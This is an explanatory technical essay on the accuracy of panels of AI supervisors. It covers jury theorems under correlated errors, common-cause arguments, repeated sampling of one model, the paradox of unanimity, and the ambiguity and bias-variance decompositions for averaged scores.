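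The first theorem uses a solution by Raghu Raj Bahadur and sets all the higher-order correlations to zero. With q = 1 − p and k = (n−1)/2, the majority's accuracy is then

Pₙ − ρn(n−1)(p−½) C(n−2, k)(pq)ᵏ,

where Pₙ is Condorcet's value for independent voters. When p is above one half, positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy and negative correlation raises it. For three supervisors with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.29, accuracy falls from 78.4% to 71.2%.

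Under this theorem, adding voters can also make the majority less accurate. With the same p and ρ, five supervisors are right only 68.6% of the time, which is worse than either three supervisors or one. Berg (1996), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting*, likewise found that under fairly strong pairwise dependence a larger jury need not be more reliable. Kaniovski shows that at some size, adding voters starts to help again. But the formula works only up to a certain correlation, above which some of the implied probabilities are negative. For nine supervisors at p = 0.7 that limit is ρ = 0.22, so the theorem cannot describe such a panel with a correlation of 0.4.

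The second theorem uses the distribution closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences, among those with the required accuracy and correlation. Under simple majority rule, correlation then has no effect on the probability that the majority is right. In the example with three supervisors, correlation makes "all right" and "all wrong" each nine percentage points more likely, and each of the six split patterns three points less likely. Three of those six patterns have a right majority, so their combined loss of nine points cancels the nine-point gain from "all right".

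| Three voters, p = 0.7 | All right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| **ρ = 0.29, lowest bound** | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| **ρ = 0.29, first theorem** | 46.9% | 24.3% | 20.7% | 8.1% | 71.2% |
| **ρ = 0.29, second theorem** | 43.3% | 35.1% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 78.4% |
| **ρ = 0.29, highest bound** | 40% | 45% | 0% | 15% | 85% |

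Real supervisors need not follow either distribution. Kaniovski chose them because they give explicit formulas, and the second theorem is best read as a counterexample to the idea that positive correlation must make a majority less accurate. Even under that theorem, correlated errors can still do harm if a developer requires all three supervisors to approve a solution. If each supervisor is equally good at recognising right and wrong solutions, three independent supervisors would all accept a wrong solution 2.7% of the time, while the three correlated ones would do so 11.7% of the time.

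### When the effective number is a fair guide

If a developer uses a panel's mean score, or the share of its members that choose a label, the effective number of votes gives the exact reduction in variance, regardless of higher-order correlations. The accuracy of a majority vote depends instead on how often more than half of the votes are right.

The effective number is also awkward to interpret as a jury size. Two independent votes with a coin flip for ties are no more accurate than one, so a panel with two effective votes would seem to gain nothing. In the three-voter example, all four correlated panels have an effective number of 1.91, but the accuracy of their majority votes ranges from 55% to 85%.

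The effective number of votes is a reasonable guide to a majority's accuracy when the share of right votes varies smoothly across questions, without separate clusters, because the mean and variance of that share then largely determine how often it falls below one half. This is true of the urn, which has a ceiling of four effective votes. Four independent voters with a competence of two thirds, again with a coin flip for ties, are right 74.1% of the time, close to the urn's limit of 75%. The effective number fails as a guide when the questions form distinct groups, as in the opinion-leader example. The followers have a ceiling of 6.25 effective votes, but their majority only gets to 70%, while five independent supervisors at p = 0.7 would be right 83.7% of the time and seven would be right 87.4%.

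A developer who has measured the error correlation already has correct labels for some questions and can use them to count how often the majority was right. That count measures the existing panel's accuracy better than any figure derived from ρ. The effective number is more useful for judging whether a larger panel of similar supervisors would be worth its cost, but only if the new members' errors correlate with the old members' errors as strongly as the old members' errors correlate with each other.

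### Votes that share one normal factor

To predict the accuracy of a larger panel, one has to assume a full distribution. A common choice is a single normally distributed factor that affects all the votes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply it to panels of language models. For each question, supervisor i has an unobserved score

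Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1−ρ) εᵢ,

where W is common to the whole panel, εᵢ belongs to supervisor i alone, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The supervisor is right if Zᵢ is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This makes its competence p. Here ρ is a latent correlation, meaning that it holds between the unobserved scores and not between the votes.

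Once W is known, the votes are independent, and each is right with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ W)/√(1−ρ)).

In a very large panel, the share of right votes settles at this value. It exceeds one half exactly when W is below Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, so the majority's accuracy approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ is 0.842/0.762 = 1.105, so the majority's accuracy approaches a limit of about 86.5% as supervisors are added. This ρ is roughly the average that Li and Hai estimated between open-weight models from different families when the answer under judgment was right. A majority of three such supervisors is right about 83% of the time, and a majority of nine about 85%. With independent supervisors, the figures would be 89.6% and 98%. Voting therefore reduces a single supervisor's 20% error rate to 13.5% at best, about two thirds of what it was.

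The limit is sensitive to the latent correlation ρ. It would be 95.7% at ρ = 0.24 and only 81.9% at ρ = 0.85. Changing the voting threshold doesn't remove the problem. Li and Hai prove that if errors correlate on both right and wrong answers, every rule that uses only the votes has an error rate that stays above zero however large the panel.

This floor results partly from the normal distribution. W can take any value, so for any positive ρ it lowers every supervisor's chance of being right below one half on some questions, and Peleg and Zamir's condition always fails. There would be no floor in a panel like the one with easy and hard questions, where competence never drops below one half. The 86.5% figure therefore depends on the supervisors' shared difficulties being roughly normally distributed and sometimes severe, as well as on the correlation.

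Latent correlation is also easy to mistake for the correlation between votes, which is lower in this example. To get the vote correlation from the latent one, Li and Hai calculate the probability that two scores with correlation ρ are both at most Φ⁻¹(p), subtract p², and divide by p(1−p). With p = 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.58, two supervisors are both right on 69.7% of questions, and their votes have a correlation of (0.697 − 0.64)/0.16, or about 0.35. The effective number of votes therefore cannot exceed 1/0.35, or about 2.8. Using the latent correlation by mistake would give a limit of 1.7.

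## Questions that mislead every supervisor

In Li and Hai's model, a shared factor of unspecified origin lowers every supervisor's chance of being right on the same questions. A developer can stop supervisors from copying one another by keeping them apart, but their votes can still be dependent.

### Common causes

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, stops them from communicating, and adopts the majority's view. The economists' errors will still correlate because they read the same published evidence. If that evidence makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. They may also rely on the same theory, such as one that assumes the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure lenders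 against default) barely move together. Weather that gave them all a headache could also correlate their errors.

Supervisors that grade the same solution read the same text, so one plausible but false step can fool them all. They may have learned the same concepts and methods from similar training data, and the developer may have given them the same badly worded instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common causes like these usually make errors positively correlated. One supervisor's error makes it more likely that a common cause was misleading, and therefore that the others erred too.

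Even the true label can be a common cause of errors. Suppose half of the solutions are right, and each supervisor accepts 90% of the right ones but rejects only 60% of the wrong ones. Average competence is 75%, and the supervisors' errors have a correlation of 0.12 because they all do worse on wrong solutions.

According to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, if events that do not affect each other coincide more often than chance would predict, they have common causes, and they become independent once those causes are held fixed. Many jury theorems therefore hold the true label fixed and assume only that the supervisors' answers are independent given that label. This removes the correlation of 0.12 in the example, but not any correlation that comes from a shared text or shared training data.

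### Independence against competence

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argued that no single notion of probability justifies both independence and competence. The later paper with Spiekermann develops the argument, which has three premises:

1. Votes that do not influence each other are independent once all their common causes are fixed, but usually not before.
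2. Some combinations of common causes are misleading, and given one of these a voter is more likely to be wrong than right.
3. Condorcet's conclusions require voters to be independent given some set of facts and also to have a competence above one half whatever those facts turn out to be.

If we hold few facts fixed, competence is plausible, because a voter who is usually right over a broad range of questions can count as competent despite some bad failures. But common causes can then vary, so the votes are not independent. Holding all the common causes fixed restores independence, but then voters have to be competent under every combination of them, including the misleading ones. For example, a juror may be right in most trials but wrong in most trials where an honest-seeming witness is lying.

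The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The two requirements are logically consistent, and a panel that never met a misleading question could satisfy both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one possible exception, in which every new voter brings new, independent evidence. For example, doctors might each run a separate test for the same virus. But something about the patient's body could interfere with all the tests, which would again be a common cause. Supervisors that each run their own tests on a program come closer to this exception than supervisors that all read the same code, although a mistake in the program's specification could still mislead all of them.

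For a panel of models, holding the question, the solution and the instructions constant also holds many of the common causes constant. Let θ be a supervisor's competence on a given question under those conditions. A large panel's accuracy then depends on how θ varies across questions, especially on how often it falls below one half.

### Two theorems for conditional independence

The conditional jury theorem keeps both of Condorcet's conclusions. It assumes that votes are independent given certain facts, and that for any value of those facts, all voters have the same competence, above one half. Condorcet's theorem then applies to each value separately, so its conclusions also hold on average over all values.

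Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, allows for misleading questions. It keeps conditional independence and equal competence on each question, but assumes only a "tendency to competence". This means that for every ε above zero, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as common as one of ½ − ε. Questions with a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as questions with 0.4, those with 0.9 at least as common as those with 0.1, and so on. Under these premises, adding two voters never lowers the majority's accuracy, which approaches

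P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½).

Suppose supervisors err independently on any given question and each has the same chance of being right. Condorcet's theorem and its counterparts for chances at or below one half then apply to each question separately. As the panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on questions where the facts favour the truth, meaning that each supervisor is more likely to be right than wrong. It becomes almost certain to be wrong where the facts mislead, and it is right half the time where they are neutral. The panel's overall accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the facts favour the truth, plus half the share on which they are neutral.

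The formula for adding two voters, from the proof of Condorcet's theorem, explains why accuracy never falls. On a question with competence θ, two more voters change the accuracy of a panel of n = 2k + 1 by

C(n, k) (θ(1−θ))ᵏ⁺¹ (2θ − 1).

The product θ(1−θ) is the same at ½ + ε and ½ − ε, while 2θ − 1 has the same size but the opposite sign. So the gain on a question with competence 0.6 exactly offsets the loss on a question with competence 0.4. Questions with competence ½ + ε are at least as common as those with competence ½ − ε, so the total change cannot be negative.

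Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the condition with voters whose competence is 1 on 10% of questions, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. Their average competence is 57%. A majority vote of three such voters is right 58.7% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 60.8% of the time. As more voters are added, accuracy approaches 65%, the share of questions on which competence is above one half.

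### When all jurors see the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, had earlier found a limit of this kind in a model with one common cause, the shared evidence. In their model the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, so once the evidence is fixed, whether the defendant is guilty makes no difference to how anyone votes. They define competence as the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and they assume it is above one half for every body of evidence. The ideal observer does not know the truth either, so misleading evidence, such as an innocent person's hair blown to the crime scene by the wind, fools this observer too.

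Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror agrees with the ideal observer 75% of the time. A juror can be right by reading good evidence well or by misreading misleading evidence, which gives

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

A majority vote of nine jurors agrees with the ideal observer 95.1% of the time and is right 86.1% of the time. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches 90%, the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because voting corrects jurors' mistakes in interpreting the evidence but not errors in the evidence itself.

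Dietrich and List also show that proof beyond reasonable doubt may be impossible for a jury of any size. With even prior odds, a unanimous vote by a huge jury shows only what the ideal observer would conclude. In this example the ideal observer is right 90% of the time, so a court that required 95% certainty could never convict. Under Condorcet's premises, a unanimous vote by three jurors with a competence of 0.75 would be enough, since it would make guilt 27 times as likely as innocence.

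How well this model fits an AI panel depends on the task. A short summary of a patient's history may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so even an ideal supervisor can err, and correcting the error may require another test. But the text of a complete mathematical proof does settle whether the proof is valid. Supervisors can still make the same mistake about a proof, but only because they share a weakness in reading it, and a better supervisor could correct the mistake.

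### Two mixtures of questions

The average competence and error correlation of a panel do not reveal how many questions mislead it. Consider two mixtures:

- In mixture A, every supervisor has a competence of 0.85 on 80% of questions and 0.10 on the other 20%.
- In mixture B, every supervisor has a competence of 1 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half.

Average competence is 70% in both. When votes are independent given the question, the error correlation is the variance of θ divided by p(1−p), where p is the average competence. The variance is 0.09 in both mixtures, so the correlation is 0.09/0.21, or about 0.43, and neither panel can ever have more than 2.33 effective votes. Yet the panels move in opposite directions as they grow:

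| Majority right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixture A** | 70.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 80% |
| **Mixture B** | 70.0% | 67.6% | 65.9% | 63.3% | 57.7% | 50% |

In A, going from one voter to three raises accuracy on the easy questions from 85% to 93.9% and lowers it on the misleading ones from 10% to 2.8%. Accuracy on the misleading questions was so low to begin with that it could not fall much further. In B, voting can't help on the easy half because the supervisors are already perfect there, and on the other half it makes a small disadvantage large.

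Dietrich and Spiekermann give a milder version of B, with a competence of 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.49 on the rest. Average competence is 74%. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy again approaches 50%, but it falls slowly. A majority vote among 1,001 is still right about 63% of the time.

Mixture A does not satisfy the tendency to competence condition, because supervisors have a competence of 0.10 on 20% of questions and a competence of 0.90 on none. Its reliability still increases with every added pair of supervisors. The condition is sufficient for reliability to grow but not necessary, so a developer whose panel violates it cannot conclude that adding supervisors would reduce reliability.

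The mixtures also show how improving supervisors differs from adding more of them. Suppose better training raises competence in A from 0.10 to 0.55 on half of the misleading questions. The average rises by 4.5 points to 74.5%, and the limit rises from 80% to 90%. If training instead adds the same 4.5 points by raising competence on the easy questions from 0.85 to about 0.91, the limit stays at 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly argue that education and discussion matter a great deal in a democracy if they can turn misleading questions into easy ones. They look unimportant in Condorcet's theorem because a large enough crowd makes up for any competence above one half.

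### Asking one model many times

An easy way to get more votes is to sample several answers from one model. For a given question and prompt, separately generated samples are independent and come from the same distribution, so conditional independence and equal competence hold automatically. If there are only two possible labels, the limit above applies. With more options, plurality voting approaches the model's most frequent answer on each question, and accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

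Repeated sampling can therefore make a supervisor worse at catching a particular mistake. If a model accepts a certain flawed proof 60% of the time, a single call catches the flaw 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 25 calls catches it only 15% of the time.

Over a whole set of questions, the majority's accuracy can rise and then fall as calls are added. Suppose a model has a competence of 0.85 on two thirds of the questions and 0.40 on the rest, which again averages 70%. The majority's accuracy rises to 75.5% with seven calls, then falls to 71.8% with 25 and approaches 66.7% as more are added. The error correlation is 0.21, half that of mixture A, yet the limit is much lower than mixture A's.

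The formula for adding two voters explains why accuracy rises and then falls. As a panel grows, the gain or loss from each added pair on a group of questions shrinks roughly in proportion to powers of θ(1−θ). This product is larger when θ is nearer one half, so the changes shrink more slowly there. Here the product is 0.13 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the misleading ones, so the gains fade first and the losses continue. In mixture A the products are 0.13 and 0.09, so the gains last longer than the losses.

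*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) derives this pattern and reports it in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already dated at the time. On 500 fact-checking questions with four options, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from two to 1,000. More calls helped on questions where the right answer was the model's most likely answer and hurt on the rest. On one question in the second group, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over enough calls was bound to give the wrong answer.

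Chen and colleagues also simulated mixtures of easy and hard questions with known competences. When competence was 0.85 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, accuracy rose and then fell as calls were added. When competence on hard questions was 0.1 instead, accuracy rose steadily if 60% of the questions were easy, but fell and then rose if only 40% were. (The printed conditions of their theorem on these patterns contain an error, but the formula in its proof gives the right cases.) Measuring competence on a small sample of questions can therefore indicate roughly how many calls to make.

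Later results for small open-weight models suggest that repeated sampling often changes very little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics, knowledge and science questions. Going from two samples to 30 raised the accuracy of a plurality vote by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the set. They also estimated each model's answer probabilities on every question and used them to predict the vote's accuracy at ten team sizes, with an average error of about half a point. This is partly circular for the teams of 30, because their answers supplied the estimates, but the average also covers the smaller teams.

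The samples gained so little because a model tended to be either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a question. The correlation between samples averaged 0.78. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that for two-way questions this puts a bound on what any number of samples can do. An unlimited vote replaces θ by 1 if it is above one half and by 0 if it is below, which changes accuracy on that question by the smaller of θ and 1−θ. This is at most 2θ(1−θ), because the larger of the two is at least one half. Averaged over questions, θ(1−θ) equals p(1−p)(1−ρ), so voting can change overall accuracy by at most

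2p(1−p)(1−ρ).

For mixtures A and B, the bound is 24 points, and the actual changes are a gain of 10 points and a loss of 20. With p = 0.7 and a correlation of 0.78, the bound is about 9 points. The real models' predicted gains were only a small fraction of the bound.

The prompts in these experiments asked for the answer before the explanation, which probably made samples more alike. Two models reasoned before answering anyway, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 samples, while the others gained or lost at most one point. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised one model's sampling temperature, its samples became less correlated and more questions had at least one correct answer among 30 samples. The vote was no more accurate, though, because the added variety produced different wrong answers.

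### The paradox of unanimity

In Dietrich and List's model, each further unanimous vote adds less confidence, up to a ceiling. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses cases in which confidence can fall, because a long run of agreeing results becomes evidence that something has gone wrong with the test.

Their simplest example is a laboratory test for the origin of a Roman pot, and its numbers carry over to a panel. Suppose half of the solutions are right, and each supervisor normally accepts 70% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. On 1% of questions, however, some feature of the text makes each supervisor accept with a probability of 90% whether the solution is right or wrong. Nobody can see which questions these are. If all n supervisors accept, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that the solution is right as

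(0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.9ⁿ).

| Unanimous acceptances | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No hidden failure** | 70.0% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| **Hidden failure on 1% of questions** | 69.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 62.3% |

Confidence that a solution is right is highest when five supervisors all accept it, and ten unanimous acceptances are weaker evidence than three. Twenty normal supervisors would all accept a right solution less than 0.1% of the time, but twenty supervisors under the hidden failure would all accept about 12% of the time. The probability that the failure is present therefore rises from 1% before the vote to 6.5% after five acceptances and 75% after twenty.

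In this example, the solution is more likely to be right if one or two votes go against it than if the vote is unanimous. The probability is 90.0% after a vote of ten to nothing, 96.9% after nine to one and 98.6% after eight to two. Under Condorcet's premises, a larger margin would always be stronger evidence that the solution is right. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to condemn. Their calculation, which uses a published estimate of how often juries err, supports the rule qualitatively. But they note that real judges talk to each other and that the court's error rates would have depended on the standards of evidence and proof of the day.

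They also modelled police line-ups, using error rates from an eyewitness experiment. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%.

Confidence falls back towards 50% only if supervisors accept solutions more often during the failure than they normally accept right ones, and accept right and wrong solutions equally often. If they normally accepted 95% of right solutions, a failure in which they accepted 90% of all solutions would not cause this decline. If they could still partly tell right from wrong during the failure, confidence would dip and eventually recover.

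In mixture A, 90% of votes on a misleading question go to the wrong label, while only 85% of votes on an easy question go to the right one. A unanimous panel of nine is therefore right 70.5% of the time, compared with 79.6% for all majority votes of nine, and a unanimous panel of 25 is right 49% of the time. In mixture B, the supervisors always agree on the easy half of the questions and usually split on the other half, so a unanimous panel of nine is right 99% of the time. The number of supervisors that agree doesn't show which mixture a real panel resembles, so that has to be measured.

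## Averaged scores: ambiguity, covariance and diversity

When a panel averages its supervisors' numerical scores, the ambiguity decomposition holds exactly, without the assumptions about competence and independence that jury theorems need.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose m supervisors give an answer the scores s₁, …, sₘ. Let s̄ be their mean and t the true score. Each supervisor's error has two parts:

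sᵢ − t = (sᵢ − s̄) + (s̄ − t).

Square both sides and average over the supervisors. The cross term is 2(s̄ − t) times the mean of sᵢ − s̄, which is zero because s̄ is the mean. Rearranging what remains gives

(s̄ − t)² = mean of (sᵢ − t)² − mean of (sᵢ − s̄)².

The squared error of the average is therefore the average squared error minus the spread of the scores around their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby called this spread the ambiguity. Their version also covers weighted averages, provided the weights sum to one and every mean uses the same weights.

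For example, suppose three supervisors score a correct solution, whose true score is 1, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.1167. The mean score is 0.7, and the ambiguity is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0267. The squared error of the mean score is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the average squared error minus the ambiguity, 0.1167 − 0.0267.

The averaged score has a smaller squared error than the members have on average, but a larger one than the supervisor that gave 0.9, whose squared error is 0.01. On a single question whose true score is 0 or 1, averaging can never beat the best member, because scores between 0 and 1 all err in the same direction and so can't cancel each other's errors. Averaging can beat the best member over several questions. If one supervisor gives two correct solutions 0.9 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9, each has a mean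 squared error of 0.13, while their average gives both solutions 0.7 and has a mean squared error of 0.09.

The ambiguity does not depend on the true score t, so a developer can measure it on answers that nobody has labelled. If the solution above were wrong, with a true score of 0, the equation would be 0.49 = 0.5167 − 0.0267, with the same ambiguity as before. Since the left side of the equation is never negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Widely spread scores therefore guarantee that some supervisors are far off, but errors can also be large when scores are close together, because the supervisors may all make similar errors.

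Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose which examples to label. They trained five small neural networks to reproduce a square wave, adding one labelled example at a time. Choosing the most ambiguous of 800 random candidates each time led to lower error, and less variation between runs, than choosing examples at random. A developer could send human experts the answers on which supervisors' scores differ most, though this would miss mistakes that all the supervisors share.

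### The same identity under another name

In *Leveraging Diversity*, the social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem. He illustrates it with Francis Galton's data on a crowd that guessed the weight of a steer. The average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their diversity was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the crowd's average guess was 0.6. A typical guess was about 54 pounds off, while the average guess was off by less than one pound.

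The crowd's accuracy depended on high guesses happening to balance low ones almost exactly, as well as on diversity. If everyone had guessed 50 pounds more, the guesses would have been just as diverse, but their average would have been about 50 pounds too high.

If two panels have the same average error, the one with more ambiguity has the more accurate average. But *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that making a group more diverse can often raise its average error too. For example, if the supervisor that scored the right solution 0.5 had scored it 0.2, the ambiguity would have more than tripled, from 0.0267 to 0.0867, but the average squared error would have risen from 0.1167 to 0.2467, and the panel's error from 0.09 to 0.16.

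*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that ability and diversity do not play symmetric roles in the theorem. The bound on ambiguity shows this asymmetry. If the average error falls to zero, the panel's error does too, and no diversity is left. Raising diversity alone can't have the same effect, because diversity can never exceed the average error.

The weaker claim, that the average score beats the average member, holds for any strictly convex measure of error, not only squared error, as long as the scores are not all equal. Roughly, a measure is strictly convex if each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last. The claim can fail if each further step adds a smaller penalty. For example, if the penalty is the square root of the error, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 for a correct solution have an average penalty of 0.51, while their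 mean of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.55. Marking votes as right or wrong is not a convex measure either, so majority votes need separate treatment.

### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes scores that a panel has already given. Predicting what a larger panel would do requires separating errors that would recur from errors due to chance. Suppose each supervisor were trained and run many times, with chance deciding things like the network's starting weights and the words it samples. A supervisor's systematic error b on a question is the difference between its average score over these repetitions and the truth. Its variance is the average squared distance of its scores from that average. Its expected squared error is b² plus the variance. Following Wood, Mu and colleagues, "bias" here means b², not b.

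The average score of a panel also has a bias and a variance. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived the panel's expected error from the properties of its members. The panel's systematic error is the mean b̄ of theirs, and its variance follows in the same way as that of the share of right votes. With v̄ for the mean variance and c̄ for the mean covariance over all pairs, the expected squared error is

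b̄² + v̄/m + (1 − 1/m)c̄.

*Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) notes that an equivalent formula appeared in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. Holding shares in many companies protects an investor when a single company does badly, but not when the whole market falls. The covariance term corresponds to this market-wide risk.

If all members have the same systematic error b and variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

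b² + σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/m).

If supervisors have b = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, one supervisor's score has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.050. Averaging nine scores reduces the error to 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.644 = 0.036, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it to 0.01 + 0.024 = 0.034. If the scores were uncorrelated, the error would be 0.014 with nine supervisors and 0.010 with an unlimited number.

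Averaging divides the variance σ² by the effective number of votes, which is 1.55 for nine of these supervisors and can't exceed 1.67 however many are added. It doesn't reduce the bias of 0.01, whatever the correlation, so a developer who knows only ρ can't tell how accurate the panel's scores will be.

### Diversity as the third term

Wood and colleagues start from the ambiguity decomposition instead. They take its expected value and then split each member's expected error into bias and variance. They also allow for a truth that varies. The result is

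expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is the expected ambiguity.

Noise is error that no prediction can avoid, so adding supervisors can't reduce it. Suppose 80% of people would call an essay good (coded as 1) and the rest would call it bad (coded as 0). The best possible score is 0.8, and its expected squared error against a random person's verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

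For supervisors with the same systematic error, diversity is σ²(1−ρ)(1 − 1/m). The example above, with no noise, then looks like this:

| b = 0.1, σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.6 | 1 supervisor | 9 supervisors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average bias** | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| **Average variance** | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| **Diversity** | 0 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| **Expected squared error** | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

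Both formulas give the same totals. Covariance compares members in pairs and can be positive or negative, while diversity measures how far members' scores are from the panel's combined score and is never negative. The diversity formula also extends to measures of error where the formula for the variance of a sum doesn't apply.

### Why not maximize diversity?

More diversity doesn't always lower the panel's error, even though the formula subtracts it, because a developer can raise diversity at will by making the supervisors worse. For example, adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each of the nine supervisors' scores raises diversity from 0.014 to 0.050. But it raises the average variance even more, from 0.040 to 0.080, so the panel's expected error rises from 0.036 to 0.040.

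Brown and colleagues identify a term that appears in both the average squared error and the diversity. It is the average variance plus the spread of the members' systematic errors. Anything that increases this term adds the same amount to both, so the extra diversity only cancels the extra error. The panel improves when its combined bias, its variance or the covariance between its members falls.

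Experiments by Wood and colleagues show the same thing in trained models. When they trained ensembles to recognize handwritten digits, small neural networks were considerably more diverse than larger ones, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because their average bias and variance were lower. When the researchers changed only the number of networks, the squared correlation between diversity and the ensemble's advantage over its average member was above 0.99. When they kept ten decision trees and changed the trees' depth, which also changes bias and variance, the squared correlation was about 0.59. A diversity score is therefore a poor way to choose between panels whose members differ in quality.

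Developers can control diversity when they train an ensemble's members. Brown and colleagues consider training the members on their average error minus κ times their ambiguity. With κ = 0, each member learns separately, and with κ = 1, the whole ensemble learns as if it were a single model. The best setting depends on the problem. Developers who assemble a panel from finished language models have to get diversity by choosing which models to include instead.

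### A combining rule for each measure of error

The ambiguity decomposition holds for squared error when scores are combined by the arithmetic mean, but other error measures need other combining rules. When scores are probabilities, a common measure is cross-entropy, which equals −ln q when a supervisor gives probability q to the correct label. For cross-entropy, the decomposition holds with the normalized geometric mean, which multiplies the m supervisors' probabilities for each label, takes the m-th root, and rescales the results to sum to one. With two labels, this is the same as averaging the log-odds, ln(q/(1−q)), and converting the average back to a probability.

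Suppose the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 are probabilities that a solution is correct. The two rules then compare as follows:

| | Probability of "correct" | Loss if correct | Loss if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average member** | n/a | 0.385 | 1.400 |
| **Normalized geometric mean** | 0.734 | 0.309 | 1.324 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 0.700 | 0.357 | 1.204 |

The geometric rule improves on the average member by 0.076 whichever label is true, so its ambiguity can be calculated without knowing the correct labels. The arithmetic mean improves on the average member by 0.028 if the solution is correct and by 0.196 if it is not. Wood and colleagues prove that the arithmetic mean never does worse than the average member under cross-entropy, but the size of the gain depends on the label.

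This does not make the geometric rule more accurate. Wood and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they cite earlier work in which either rule could be more accurate. The geometric rule lets a nearly certain supervisor strongly influence the result. If two supervisors give a solution a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.60 and the geometric rule gives 0.30. The lower score is useful if the third supervisor has found a real flaw, but harmful if it is merely overconfident.

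Squared error and cross-entropy are both Bregman divergences, a family of losses each defined by a strictly convex curve. The loss is how far the curve lies above its tangent at the prediction q, measured at the true value t. For the curve q², this is (t − q)². The combined prediction is the point where the curve's slope equals the average of its slopes at the individual predictions. For q² the slope is 2q, so the combined prediction is the arithmetic mean. For cross-entropy the slope is the log-odds, so combining predictions means averaging their log-odds.

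David Pfau derived the split into noise, bias and variance for all Bregman divergences in a 2013 note, *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025). Wood and colleagues left open whether other losses allow it. Heskes's *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) answers that only Bregman divergences do, up to an invertible change of variables, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction. Neither absolute error, whose matching rule is the median, nor a count of right and wrong votes can be split this way.

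### Members with different systematic errors

All nine supervisors in the running example have a systematic error of +0.1, so their average has it too. Now suppose five of them score 0.1 too high on average and four score 0.1 too low, with everything else as before. The average of their squared systematic errors is still 0.01, but the panel's systematic error is only 0.1/9 = 0.011, which squares to about 0.0001. The panel's expected squared error falls from 0.036 to 0.026, which is lower than any number of supervisors like the original nine could achieve.

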